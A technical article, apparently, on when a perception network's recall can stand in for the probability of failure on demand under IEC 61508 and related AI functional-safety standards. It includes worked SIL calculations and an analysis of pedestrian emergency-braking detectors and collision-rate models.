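# Recall and the probability of failure on demand in machine-learned perception for safety functions

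## Failure on demand, recall, and when one can stand for the other

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel rises too far or braking a robot arm when someone walks up to it. Engineers rate such a function by how likely it is to fail when it is needed. The parts that trigger these functions have traditionally been simple, such as pressure switches and light curtains, and later short programs. A neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting many parameters to example data, can find a person or an obstacle in a camera image, which none of these parts can do. Designers of vehicles, trains and factory robots therefore want to let a network trigger the stop.

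People who build such networks already measure *recall*, the share of objects that a network finds. One minus recall, the share it misses, can sometimes be used as the probability of failure in the safety calculation. This depends, among other things, on what the tester counted as one trial and how the test cases were selected.

### Demands, failures and integrity levels

The general standard for the field is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published between 1998 and 2000 and revised in 2010. It defines a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" of some equipment with respect to a specific hazardous event. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) reproduces this definition. Under this definition, a robot that stops for people and also stops when its motor overheats has two safety functions,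 each with its own target.

A *demand* is one occasion that calls for the function, such as a person entering a danger zone. The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the probability that the function does not work on that occasion. IEC 61508 uses the PFD when demands come at most once a year. When they come more often, or when the function operates continuously, it uses the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). A failure is dangerous in this sense if it leaves the function unable to act. A detector that stops the robot for a shadow has also failed, but this is a safe failure.

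The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range for each of the two measures. Each range includes its lower limit but excludes its upper one.

| SIL | Low demand: PFD | High demand or continuous: PFH, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

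In every row the columns differ by a factor of 10,000 hours, a little more than a year, which is roughly the interval between demands that separates the two modes. The mode depends on how often the function is needed, regardless of how busy the device is. An airbag controller runs whenever the car does, but crashes that require the airbag are rare. Similarly, a network that processes thirty images a second can serve a low-demand function.

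### What recall counts

To measure recall, a tester needs cases in which the right answer is known. Where an object is present and the detector reports it, the tester books a true positive (TP). Where the object is present and the detector stays silent, that is a false negative (FN). Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-negative rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} = 1 - \text{recall}.$$

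If 1,000 test cases contain a person and the detector reports 995 of them, recall is 0.995 and the false-negative rate is 0.005. Recall does not measure false alarms, so a detector that reports a person in every image has a recall of 1, although a factory could not operate with it. Most detectors give each candidate object a score and report those above a threshold. A designer can raise recall by lowering the threshold, but this also increases false alarms. A recall figure therefore describes a network at one threshold.

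Recall is the natural candidate to stand for the PFD, more than accuracy or any other common metric, because it is calculated only from cases where there was something to find. The PFD likewise covers only occasions when the function had to act.

### Where the number comes from in hardware

In conventional practice the PFD comes from broken parts. A relay works when new and breaks at some unknown moment, and nobody notices, because nothing has called on it. The fault stays until the next proof test, a periodic check in which technicians exercise the function and repair what they find. Suppose that such unnoticed dangerous faults arise at a constant rate $\lambda$. The probability that the relay has broken by time $t$ after a test is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, or about $\lambda t$ while that is small. A demand can come at any point in the interval $T$ between tests, so the average is

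$$\mathrm{PFD}_{avg} \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

The PFD in this sense is the fraction of time during which the function is out of order. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, compute it as a mean unavailability and, following IEC 61508, include only random hardware failures. Their case study is useful for thinking about networks because it separates the faults that a proof test reveals from those that only a real demand reveals. In the simplest configuration, a single channel has 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. Built-in diagnostics catch half of them at once. A half-yearly proof test catches nine tenths of the remainder, and the last tenth stays in place for the whole eight years that the calculation covers. Putting these figures into the formula above gives about 0.0027 for the faults that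 the proof test finds and about 0.0047 for those it cannot find, which are much rarer but contribute more because they are never cleared during that period.

A trained network is like an extreme form of that rarer fault. Its parameters do not wear, so if it misses crouching people in its fifth year of service, it missed them on the first day too, and a proof test cannot restore an ability it never had. The relay's unavailability rises between proof tests and drops back at each one, so testing twice as often halves its contribution. The network's contribution stays constant however often it is tested, and changes only if engineers retrain the network or the scene in front of the camera changes. The computer that runs the network does break, and its failures should be counted with the relay's.

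### The substitution and its conditions

Let a demand occur. The function fails if the detector misses, or if the detector reports the object and something further along, such as the logic or the brake, does not respond. Write $R$ for recall per demand and $h$ for the probability that the rest of the chain fails after a correct report. Then

$$\mathrm{PFD} = (1-R) + R\,h \;\le\; (1-R) + h.$$

If $h$ is negligible, PFD = 1 − recall. Four conditions have to hold for that:

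1. One trial in the recall test corresponds to one demand.
2. A true positive means a detection early enough for the function to act in time.
3. Test cases appear in the test in the same proportions as demands appear in use.
4. The rest of the chain works, or the calculation carries its failures as a separate term.

Published recall figures usually fail the first condition because they count objects in single images. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) correctly gives the SIL limits as failures per use and failures per hour, but then switches to failures per image, arguing that a classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is unusable in a car whose acceptable failure rate is once in 10⁹ images. A camera running at thirty images a second produces 108,000 images an hour. If each wrong image were a dangerous failure, one error in 10⁹ images would come to about 10⁻⁴ dangerous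 failures an hour, ten times more than even SIL 1 allows. If the function failed only after the detector had missed the same object in a long run of images, the same error rate could be far stricter than necessary. The per-image rate alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) requires that an airport taxiing system's average probability of not detecting a certain sign stay below 2 × 10⁻⁴ *per taxi operation*, or equivalently that its probability of detecting the sign be at least 0.9998. The paper treats the probability of a hit in a single image as a separate quantity and relates the two through a rule for combining images. Although the requirement doesn't use the word "recall", recall can properly stand for the probability of failure on demand here because it is measured per demand.

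The third condition has its most explicit treatment in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020). It defines the error of a network $\mathcal N$ as

$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{f_{\mathcal N}(x) \neq f(x)\}\; O_p(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the right answer for input $x$, the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the network's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and $O_p(x)$ is the probability that $x$ comes up in use. The function $O_p$ is the *operational profile*. The paper then declares this sum equivalent to the PFD of IEC 61508, which it glosses as "the expected probability of the system failing on a random demand".

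As a statement about recall this needs one correction. The sum counts every misclassification, false alarms included, and it equals one minus recall only if every input in the sum is a demand. For a camera that mostly looks at an empty floor that is badly wrong. Let a share $\pi$ of the inputs contain a person, and let $F$ be the rate of false alarms on the others. Then

$$G = \pi(1-R) + (1-\pi)F.$$

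If one input in a thousand contains a person, recall is 0.5 and there are no false alarms, $G$ is 0.0005. Read as a PFD, this value would fall in the SIL 3 band, even though the function fails on half of its demands. The profile therefore has to cover only demands. Restricting the sum to inputs that contain a person, and rescaling the weights to add up to one, turns it into the false-negative rate in use.

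Other safety papers use the same mapping without calling it recall. For driverless freight trains, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (2023) calculates a hazard rate by multiplying the frequency of obstacles or degraded data by the probability of an undetected false negative, which serves as the PFD. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) works backwards from the PFH limit and the demand rate to the acceptable probability for the learned component, using the IEC TS 62998-1 method for safety-related sensors. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) sets a target failure rate for collision avoidance, which works continuously, and a target failure probability for a manual safety shutdown, which works on demand. An engineer can then split either target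 among the components with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to the component failures that would cause it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the same distinction between rate and probability for the perception component itself, and treats the complete misdetection of an object as a failure whose probability has to come from data.

### A worked example

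Take a camera that watches an enclosure which stays locked in normal running, and which must stop the machine if a person is inside. Demands come less than once a year, so the low-demand column of the table applies. Suppose that the detector finds 99.5% of people in a test where each trial is one complete entry into the enclosure, and that the four conditions hold. The detector contributes

$$1 - 0.995 = 0.005.$$

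The rest of the chain has 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous failures per hour, and technicians test it once a year, that is, every 8,760 hours. It contributes

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 8760}{2} = 0.00438.$$

The sum is about 0.0094, just inside the numerical band for SIL 2. (The exact expression, which avoids double-counting the occasions when both parts fail, gives 0.00936.) With a recall of 0.994, the sum is 0.0104, which puts the function in the band for SIL 1.

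More frequent proof tests can partly compensate for lower recall. A test every six months cuts the hardware term to 0.0022 and the sum to 0.0072, so any recall above about 0.992 would keep the sum within the band. Reducing the 0.005 miss probability itself requires a better detector, a lower threshold, or a second, different way of detecting people.

The margin of 0.0006 is also a concern because 0.995 is an estimate from a finite test, and the true recall may well be lower by more than the margin. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, warns that single-number estimates of recall and similar metrics can give a false sense of safety. Here, an error of 0.001 in recall changes the level. A careful analyst would use the lower confidence limit on recall in the calculation instead of the estimate, and would then need a better detector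 or a bigger test.

### Whether a fixed network has a failure probability at all

Many safety engineers would object to the whole calculation. IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from *systematic* failures. The definition that ISO/IEC quotes says a systematic failure is related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like. All software failures are systematic. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper from the SLAC accelerator laboratory, states that probabilistic methods are not valid for systematic faults and that nobody can feasibly measure the failure probability of software directly.

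His example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The guidance software tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it, and the active guidance computer shut down. The backup could not take over because it ran the same software on the same data and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. Knowing how often computers break would not have predicted this failure.

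The standards therefore control software by process. According to Carrone, the risk analysis sets a SIL, and the SIL in turn sets the rigour of development, with tables of methods and management procedures for each level. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) finds the same assumption in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles: enough rigour reduces the remaining risk from software to an acceptable level. (The paper itself proposes to work with probabilities instead, and to take them from theoretical bounds on how far a network's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data.)

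Applied to a detector, the objection is that a trained network always returns the same answer for the same image. It either always misses the crouching worker in a given image or never does, so a miss probability of 0.005 would not refer to anything.

The reply is that the demands are random even though the network is not. Let $E$ be the set of demands on which the network errs. Once training is over, $E$ is fixed. Which demand comes next is not fixed, and the probability that it falls in $E$ is

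$$\mathrm{PFD} = \sum_{x \in E} p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the next demand is $x$. This is the error formula from *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, restricted to demands. An urn makes the same point: every ball in it has a definite colour, and the chance of drawing a red one is still perfectly well defined.

The reply is correct by definition, but it also shows how much this probability differs from the relay's. Suppose a network detects every standing person and misses every crouching one. In a plant where one entry in 200 involves somebody crouching, its PFD is 0.005. In a maintenance area where one entry in ten does, the same network has a PFD of 0.1. The PFD therefore depends on both the network and where it is used. The failures also cluster, unlike random hardware failures. If the same fitter crouches at the same valve every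 week, the function fails every week. In the first plant, adding a second copy of the network would leave the PFD at 0.005 because both copies miss the same people, just as Ariane's backup computer failed in the same way as the primary. Two independent detectors with the same recall would have a combined PFD of 0.000025.

Taken literally, the objection would leave the misses out of the worked example because they are systematic, which would reduce 0.0094 to 0.0044 and conceal more than half of the failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* observes that engineers currently apply the numerical targets only to random faults, although systematic faults also contribute to the real failure rate. Leaving out systematic faults is defensible for ordinary software, because its developers aim to deliver code with no known faults.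 With a detector, we already know that the set $E$ is not empty, because the recall test has sampled it. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concludes that an AI component "will have a failure probability" and must receive a share of the budget for dangerous failures. It adds that errors must be weighted by importance, not just counted.

Carrone also argues that gaining high confidence in software reliability by testing would take impracticably long. This point still holds, because the randomness of demands does not shorten the test. It matters far less for a PFD limit of 10⁻² than for a rate limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

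### Why a number in the band does not earn the level

The result of the worked example falls in the numerical band for SIL 2, but that alone does not give the function SIL 2. IEC 61508 assesses a function's architecture and *systematic capability* as well as its failure probability. For the architecture, it requires minimum levels of redundancy. Systematic capability is a grade for the quality of design and development, and the lowest grade among the devices caps the SIL of the whole function. A function with a PFD of 0.0094 therefore does not have SIL 2 if its detector has no established systematic capability. A SIL also applies to a complete safety function, so it makes little sense to speak of a "SIL 2 network".

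The process rules for requirements management and configuration control catch faults that a recall test cannot. Somebody may install the wrong version of the network, or set the threshold for the wrong camera. The test set may also lack a kind of demand that nobody thought of, in which case the measured recall is accurate only for the kinds of demand that were tested.

The existing rules do not fit networks well because software engineers in this field work from a specification and reviewers check the code against it, whereas a network learns its behaviour from data. ISO/IEC notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. A developer with an excellent recall figure may therefore satisfy the probabilistic part of the standard but have no recognised way to satisfy the rest.

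### What ISO and IEC have written on AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC makes that remark in TR 5469 (January 2024), a technical report, which is informative rather than binding. Its detailed clauses also appear in the identical Indian national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). On the dispute over systematic failure, the report's position is close to the reply above. It accepts that many trained systems are deterministic in operation, but states that their performance is typically described statistically when the input is high-dimensional and continuous. A statistical test gives a confidence interval for the error rate under a given distribution of inputs, but no hard upper limit. The report calls it a key assumption that the test data resemble the data in use closely enough, which is the third condition of the substitution.

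The report describes verifying a person-detection function on a large test database, whose size and coverage follow from target failure rates and confidence intervals. Where absolute proof is impossible, it suggests deriving acceptable failure rates for AI functions from the goals for the whole system. A developer who uses recall per demand as a failure probability can fairly cite these passages in support.

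They do not justify using recall as a stand-in for the probability of failure on demand. The report warns that good accuracy is generally not enough to ensure safety, that any single metric discards information and may hide safety problems, and that metrics are only one part of an assessment. It also says that it is appropriate to raise the frequency of rare but severe events in the input data, so that frequency follows risk instead of actual occurrence. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but the raw recall on such a set is no longer the probability of success on the next demand. To get that probability, the tester has to weight the cases back to their real frequencies.

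PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a separate specification for road vehicles, handles the classification problem differently by listing "output insufficiencies" of AI elements as a distinct source of risk, alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors. A detector that works as designed but still misses one person in two hundred fits this category better than either of the older two.

The technical specification TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is to contain binding language. It started as a single document, but on 6 May 2024 ISO/IEC stopped that project and added *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* to its work programme as the first of three parts. Part 1 will hold the requirements. According to the *Artificial intelligence* project entry from DIN, the German standards institute, its scope covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions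 that guard an AI system, and AI as a development tool, and readers are to use it together with the applicable functional-safety standards. DIN describes Part 2 as guidance on the same matters. Neither scope mentions recall or a failure probability. Part 3, which gives examples of application, is the furthest along of the parts with a dated record of progress. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, though a committee draft can still change substantially before publication.

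Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the drafting of TS 22440 in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. He wrote it in the week of October 2025 when the TS 22440 group met in Sydney. He described the direction as teaching functional safety management to the AI audience: managing requirements and configurations, and solidly proving that the concept is valid. He said some people would regulate risk reduction below SIL 1 only lightly, but he had doubts about developers who put some data into a system and cheer when it behaves nicely. This is one participant's impression and does not describe any clause of the draft, but it suggests that the group is concentrating on the process side of the standard, where a developer who has only a recall figure has the least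 evidence to offer.

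## Pedestrian detection for emergency braking: what counts as a miss

An automatic emergency brake slows or stops a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. In the pedestrian version, a demand is an occasion when the car will hit somebody unless it brakes. A detection should therefore count as a true positive only if it comes early enough for the car to brake in response. Researchers usually measure recall on public benchmarks, which are shared collections of labelled images for comparing networks. The usual scoring rules do not account for speed or brakes, so the measured recall can be higher or lower than the recall relevant to a braking function.

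### The stopping distance decides

Take a car at 50 km/h, which is 13.9 m/s. Let the brakes deliver 7 m/s², and let half a second pass between the camera image and full braking. The car needs

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 \text{ m}.$$

Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second. A woman steps out from behind a parked van 24 m ahead and stops in the lane. The detector misses her in four frames and finds her in every frame from 18 m onwards. The car covers 6.9 m before the brakes act, which leaves 11.1 m for braking, and hits her at about 6.2 m/s, or 22 km/h. Further on, a man stands in the lane in full view. The detector misses him from 60 m to 40 m and finds him after that, and the car stops 19 m short of him.

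| | Woman by the van | Man on the open road |
|---|---|---|
| In view from | 24 m | 60 m |
| First detected at | 18 m | 40 m |
| Frames missed | 4 | 14 |
| Frames found | 16 | 25 |
| Recall per frame | 80% | 64% |
| Outcome | hit at 22 km/h | car stops in time |

The detector has higher recall per frame on the woman, whom the car hits, than on the man, whom it never reaches. If these two encounters were the whole test, recall per frame would be 41 out of 59, or 0.69, and recall per demand would be 0.5. The detector misses the man in 14 frames without causing a demand miss. Its four frame misses on the woman add up to a demand miss because they use up the few metres in which a detection could still have prevented the collision.

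The late detection did cut her impact speed by more than half. If the designers claim only that the function reduces injuries, they may count this as a success, but they have to decide that before the test.

The cutoff for a timely detection also depends on the assumptions about the car. With the same brakes and delay, a car needs 9 m to stop at 30 km/h and 37 m at 70 km/h. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of roadside sensors that help cars perceive pedestrians and cyclists, counts a collision as avoided only if the system perceives the person in at least three consecutive frames and early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. It assumes braking at 7.72 m/s² and 25 milliseconds for communication and processing. A car at 50 km/h then stops in about 13 m, so a detection at 18 m would be in time even if the system waited for two more frames. Any report of recall per demand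 therefore needs to state the assumed speed, deceleration and delay.

### What a benchmark counts

A detector marks each object with a box, and annotators have drawn a correct box in advance. The most common score is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap G)}{\text{area}(P \cup G)},$$

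where $P$ is the predicted box and $G$ the correct one. Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. Testers commonly accept a detection from 0.5 upwards. The driving benchmark KITTI uses overlap, and nuScenes, another driving benchmark, uses the error in the object's position. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) objects that such measures treat many kinds of error alike and may not reflect how much each one matters for safety.

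An overlap threshold can be too strict a test for emergency braking. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows one predicted box that covers only part of a pedestrian, with an overlap score of 0.3, and another that is much too large, with a score of 0.4. Both count as false positives at a threshold of 0.5, though braking would be right if either person were on a collision course. The paper defines a false negative as an image in which the network draws no box, but in its results the true positives and false negatives add up to the number of pedestrian images, so badly placed boxes apparently count as misses there too.

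Overlap can also be too lenient, because it compares areas in the image, whereas braking depends on distance along the road. Suppose the car in the example brakes at the last possible moment and the system places the person 2 m too far away. The braking then starts 2 m late, and the car hits the person at $\sqrt{2 \times 7 \times 2} \approx 5.3$ m/s, or 19 km/h, even though the box may fit perfectly.

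Class labels cause a similar mismatch. If the network labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, a benchmark counts a missed cyclist and a false pedestrian detection, but a car that brakes for both has met the demand. If the network labels a pedestrian as a lamp post and the car brakes only for people, the car fails to meet the demand even if the bounding box is accurate. Testers should therefore merge all labels that trigger the same action before counting misses.

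Benchmarks also tend to rank detectors by *average precision*, which summarises performance over all confidence thresholds and so does not give the recall at the threshold the car uses. (Precision is the share of reported objects that are really there.)

### SMIRK's requirements and results

Borg and colleagues published SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a simulator, with a complete safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK is intended only for a rural road in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. When this falls below four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, which the team calls a safety cage, rejects objects that do not resemble the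 training data. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes fully.

The requirements apply to objects with less than four seconds to collision. Within 80 m the component must identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%, place them within 50 cm of their true position, and produce false positives in no more than 0.1% of images. Within 50 m its false-negative rate must not exceed 7%. A further rule covers runs of five consecutive images at ten images a second: in 99% of these runs, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 m in at most one image. An independent group of engineers obtained these results on data that had played no part in development:

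| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement. For the five-image rule, this is true only because they test against a limit of 3% in their results section. The requirement itself sets the limit at 1%, which the complete system, including its safety cage, exceeds.

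The five-image rule comes closest to describing a demand, since missing a pedestrian for half a second can use up the time available for braking. But it counts a bad run at 75 m the same as one at 25 m, and because the runs overlap, one long miss produces many bad runs. Nobody can tell from the 2.3% how many approaches would have ended in a collision.

The network's recall is only 0.84 for people whose box touches the edge of the image, whom the paper classes as occluded. These images make up 0.5% of the data, so they hardly affect the average. They contain 165 misses, the same number as the network made within 50 m, so the two groups probably consist largely of the same images. The car has little time to brake for a person who enters the picture from the side at short range.

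The team then ran the whole system in 25 simulated encounters. It recognised the pedestrian in the first possible frame every time, so recall per demand was 1, but two encounters ended in collisions. In one, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking barely slowed the car. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m away from a car travelling at 11 m/s, which hit them at 3 m/s. No detector could have prevented either collision under these conditions. Both demands count as successes if the designers promise only to brake. If they promise to avoid collisions, they must either exclude encounters that begin inside the stopping distance or count them as failures of the function unrelated to recall.

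### The price of recall

Lowering the detection threshold makes an emergency brake respond more often to things that are not pedestrians. Borg and colleagues treat this "ghost braking" as a separate safety hazard. They rate a missed pedestrian as more severe, but expect that the driver can usually still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. This comparison depends on an attentive driver, so missed pedestrians would be a greater concern relative to ghost braking in a car without one.

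The team therefore set the threshold at the value that gave one false positive per thousand images on the development data, and accepted the resulting recall. On new data the false positives exceeded that limit, and the safety cage had to remove them. Within 80 m, it cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972, or about nine extra misses for each false positive removed. Roughly half of the 330 false positives were real children detected with inaccurate bounding boxes, for whom braking would have been right.

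This does not prove that the cage did more harm than good. Pedestrians appear in 97% of the test images, whereas most objects ahead on a real road are something else, so there would be far more opportunities for false alarms. The distribution of the added misses is more worrying. Over all distances, the cage added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them involved a single figure, a male construction worker. Once the cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later frames show, so one wrong rejection of a road worker turns a frame miss into a demand miss.

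Gharib and Bondavalli, in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems*, propose two thresholds. The system treats an object as a pedestrian above the upper threshold, does not treat it as one below the lower threshold, and makes no decision in between. They assume that few errors will remain outside the middle band, but they offer no data to support this. The proposal helps emergency braking only if "no decision" triggers a safe response, such as slowing down gently. If the car drives on, every pedestrian in the middle band is a miss and should be counted as a false negative.

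### Earlier attempts to build safety into the measure

In 2022 several groups tried to connect detection quality with safety more directly. Si, Krini and colleagues (2022), in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, define a "functional reliability" for pedestrian detection in city traffic. It combines precision, recall and IoU, with a factor that sets the influence of each. Precision stands for passenger comfort, IoU for how accurately the car can estimate distance and speed, and recall for the safety of pedestrians, so recall should have the most influence. They calculate it separately for people at 10–20 m and at 30–50 m, because they put the braking distance at 10 m for 30 km/h and 29 m for 50 km/h.

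The distance bands are a real improvement on a single average. The combined figure, however, is not a probability of failure, because better precision can offset worse recall. As an alternative, Si and colleagues plot the three values as a point in space and accept a detector only if the point lies beyond a minimum surface. This could prevent such offsetting, but they do not say where the surface should be. (They also suggest a majority vote over three frames, which helps only to the extent that misses in successive frames are independent.)

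The paper treats position error separately, as "dynamic reliability", and describes it by an average offset and a spread. In its example, the tracker reports people 1 m closer than they are on average, with a standard deviation of 1 m. If it reports somebody at 30 m, the true distance is 31 m on average and very probably more than 28 m, which is three standard deviations lower. The car should therefore brake as if the distance were 28 m. This method converts a measurement error into a braking margin, which cannot be done with a recall figure.

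### From perception errors to collisions

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, estimate the mean time between failures (MTBF) of an automated vehicle, where a failure is a collision. They multiply the rate of perception errors $\lambda_p$ by the probability $p_S$ that the car is in a situation where such an error leads to a collision:

$$\lambda = \lambda_p \, p_S, \qquad \text{MTBF} = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

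They count an error only if it changes the decision of the planning software. For a car that follows another, this means

$$d_{\text{perceived}} > d_{\text{safe}} > d_{\text{real}},$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe driving distances. The system believes that the gap is big enough when it isn't. If the detector misses the vehicle altogether, the perceived distance is infinite. A vehicle that the detector finds but places too far away counts as a miss under this rule, and a missed vehicle beyond the safe distance does not.

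The paper estimates $p_S$ from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, as the probability that the car ahead is braking or the time to collision is under five seconds. Weighted by how often cars drive at each speed, this probability is 19.9%. (The paper also gives 17.6%, which is the value for the middle speed range alone.) Human drivers on those motorways have about one severe accident in 130,000 hours. To achieve even one in 100,000 hours, a vehicle could have at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ severe misses per hour, or one in 20,000 hours.

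They also ran the calculation forwards, with a research detector that uses laser scans and has a recall of about 90%. In 1.4 hours of recordings from the Lyft driving dataset, it made three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. That is 12.1 such frames per hour, and at that rate the model predicts a collision every 0.4 hours. The detector missed about one object in ten, but only 17 of 25,200 frames contained a severe miss, so ordinary recall would have been a very poor guide to the number of severe misses.

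The 0.4 hours is only a rough figure, because Oboril and colleagues treat every frame as a new situation, which they acknowledge ignores how long a miss lasts. If the three misses count as three events, the same model gives 2.3 hours. With so few events, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.8 to 11 hours. All of these figures are far below 100,000 hours, so the conclusion that the detector is inadequate still holds. The multiplication is less reliable, because it assumes that errors are no more likely in dangerous situations than elsewhere. If heavy rain makes detection harder and driving more dangerous, the true collision rate is higher than the product.

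Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) model hazards instead of frames in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, a joint study by City, University of London and Intel. In their model, the car moves at random between states: no hazard, a correctly perceived hazard, an overlooked hazard, a hazard perceived late, a false alarm, and an accident. The main input is the probability of overlooking a hazard when one occurs, which is one minus recall per demand. From the HighD dataset, they estimate that a new hazard begins about 18 seconds after the last one ends, a demand rate far into the high-demand range of IEC 61508.

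Over 9,100 hours of driving, a miss probability of 10⁻⁴ gives an accident probability of almost 2%, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ gives 8%. The reported figure for 10⁻³ is more than 30%, although the results for the two lower miss probabilities imply about 15% if the other inputs stay the same. The stated target of one severe accident in 100,000 hours corresponds to about 9% over this period, so a recall of 0.9995 per hazard (a miss probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴) would just meet it.

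That result depends heavily on how often an overlooked hazard ends in an accident. Popov and colleagues assumed a rate of only one or two in 10,000 and did not measure it. Oboril and colleagues use nearly the same definition of a hazard, but treat every severe miss in a dangerous situation as a collision. Part of the gap is justified, because Oboril and colleagues count only misses that could cause a severe crash, but a difference of several thousandfold still rests largely on assumption. If one overlooked hazard in 1,000 led to an accident, the required miss probability would be roughly ten times lower. Deriving a recall target from an accident target therefore requires evidence on how often a miss leads to harm.

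Popov and colleagues also find that failures after a correct detection can contribute more to the accident probability than misses do. If one correctly perceived hazard in a million still ends in an accident, the accident probability over 9,100 hours exceeds 80%. The car meets well over a million hazards in that time and perceives nearly all of them, so the probability of a later failure applies to almost every demand.

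False alarms make hardly any difference in the same model, but this too follows from its inputs, which assume that at most one false alarm in 100,000 leads to an accident. Oboril and colleagues offer some physical support for a low value. At 130 km/h, a severe collision results only if a false alarm keeps the brakes on for a full second with another car less than 20 m behind. A false detection in a single frame is mostly harmless in that setting, so testers should measure how long false alarms last as well as how many occur.

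### Scoring by distance, time and outcome since 2025

More recent work applies the weighting by danger to each detection's score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the RSS distance, as Oboril and colleagues did, and treats a missed object as safety-critical if it is closer to the car than this safe distance. It also adjusts how it judges box overlap according to distance. *EPSM* (2025) weights misses by time to collision and the likely severity of the impact. Missing a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car therefore counts heavily, while missing a vehicle 50 m behind that is driving the other way does not matter.

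*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures a miss by the deceleration the car would need to avoid the collision. A similar calculation for the worked example gives 8.7 m/s² for the woman at 18 m, which is more than the 7 m/s² available, and 2.9 m/s² for the man at 40 m. The paper measures a false alarm by the total speed the car loses unnecessarily. In one case the braking was mild in every frame, never exceeding 1.6 m/s², but the car lost 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) over the whole false alarm.

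These metrics are better than plain recall for finding dangerous weaknesses, but a weighted score cannot replace a PFD because it does not give the share of demands on which the function fails. To get that share, a tester has to decide for each encounter whether the car braked in time, as *CarlaNCAP* does. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* proposes a score based on simple conditions for three-dimensional boxes and checks it against the collision rate in simulations where the car acts on the detector's output. Such a check can show that the score ranks detectors sensibly, but the collision rate is still closer to a failure probability.

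### Naming the positive class from the hazard

An emergency brake must detect people, and its dangerous error is to miss one, so "positive" naturally means "person present". Other safety functions can reverse this. For their bachelor thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) built a prototype that decides from camera images who may enter a hazardous industrial area. Somebody may get hurt if it admits an unauthorised person, whereas turning away an authorised one is only an inconvenience.

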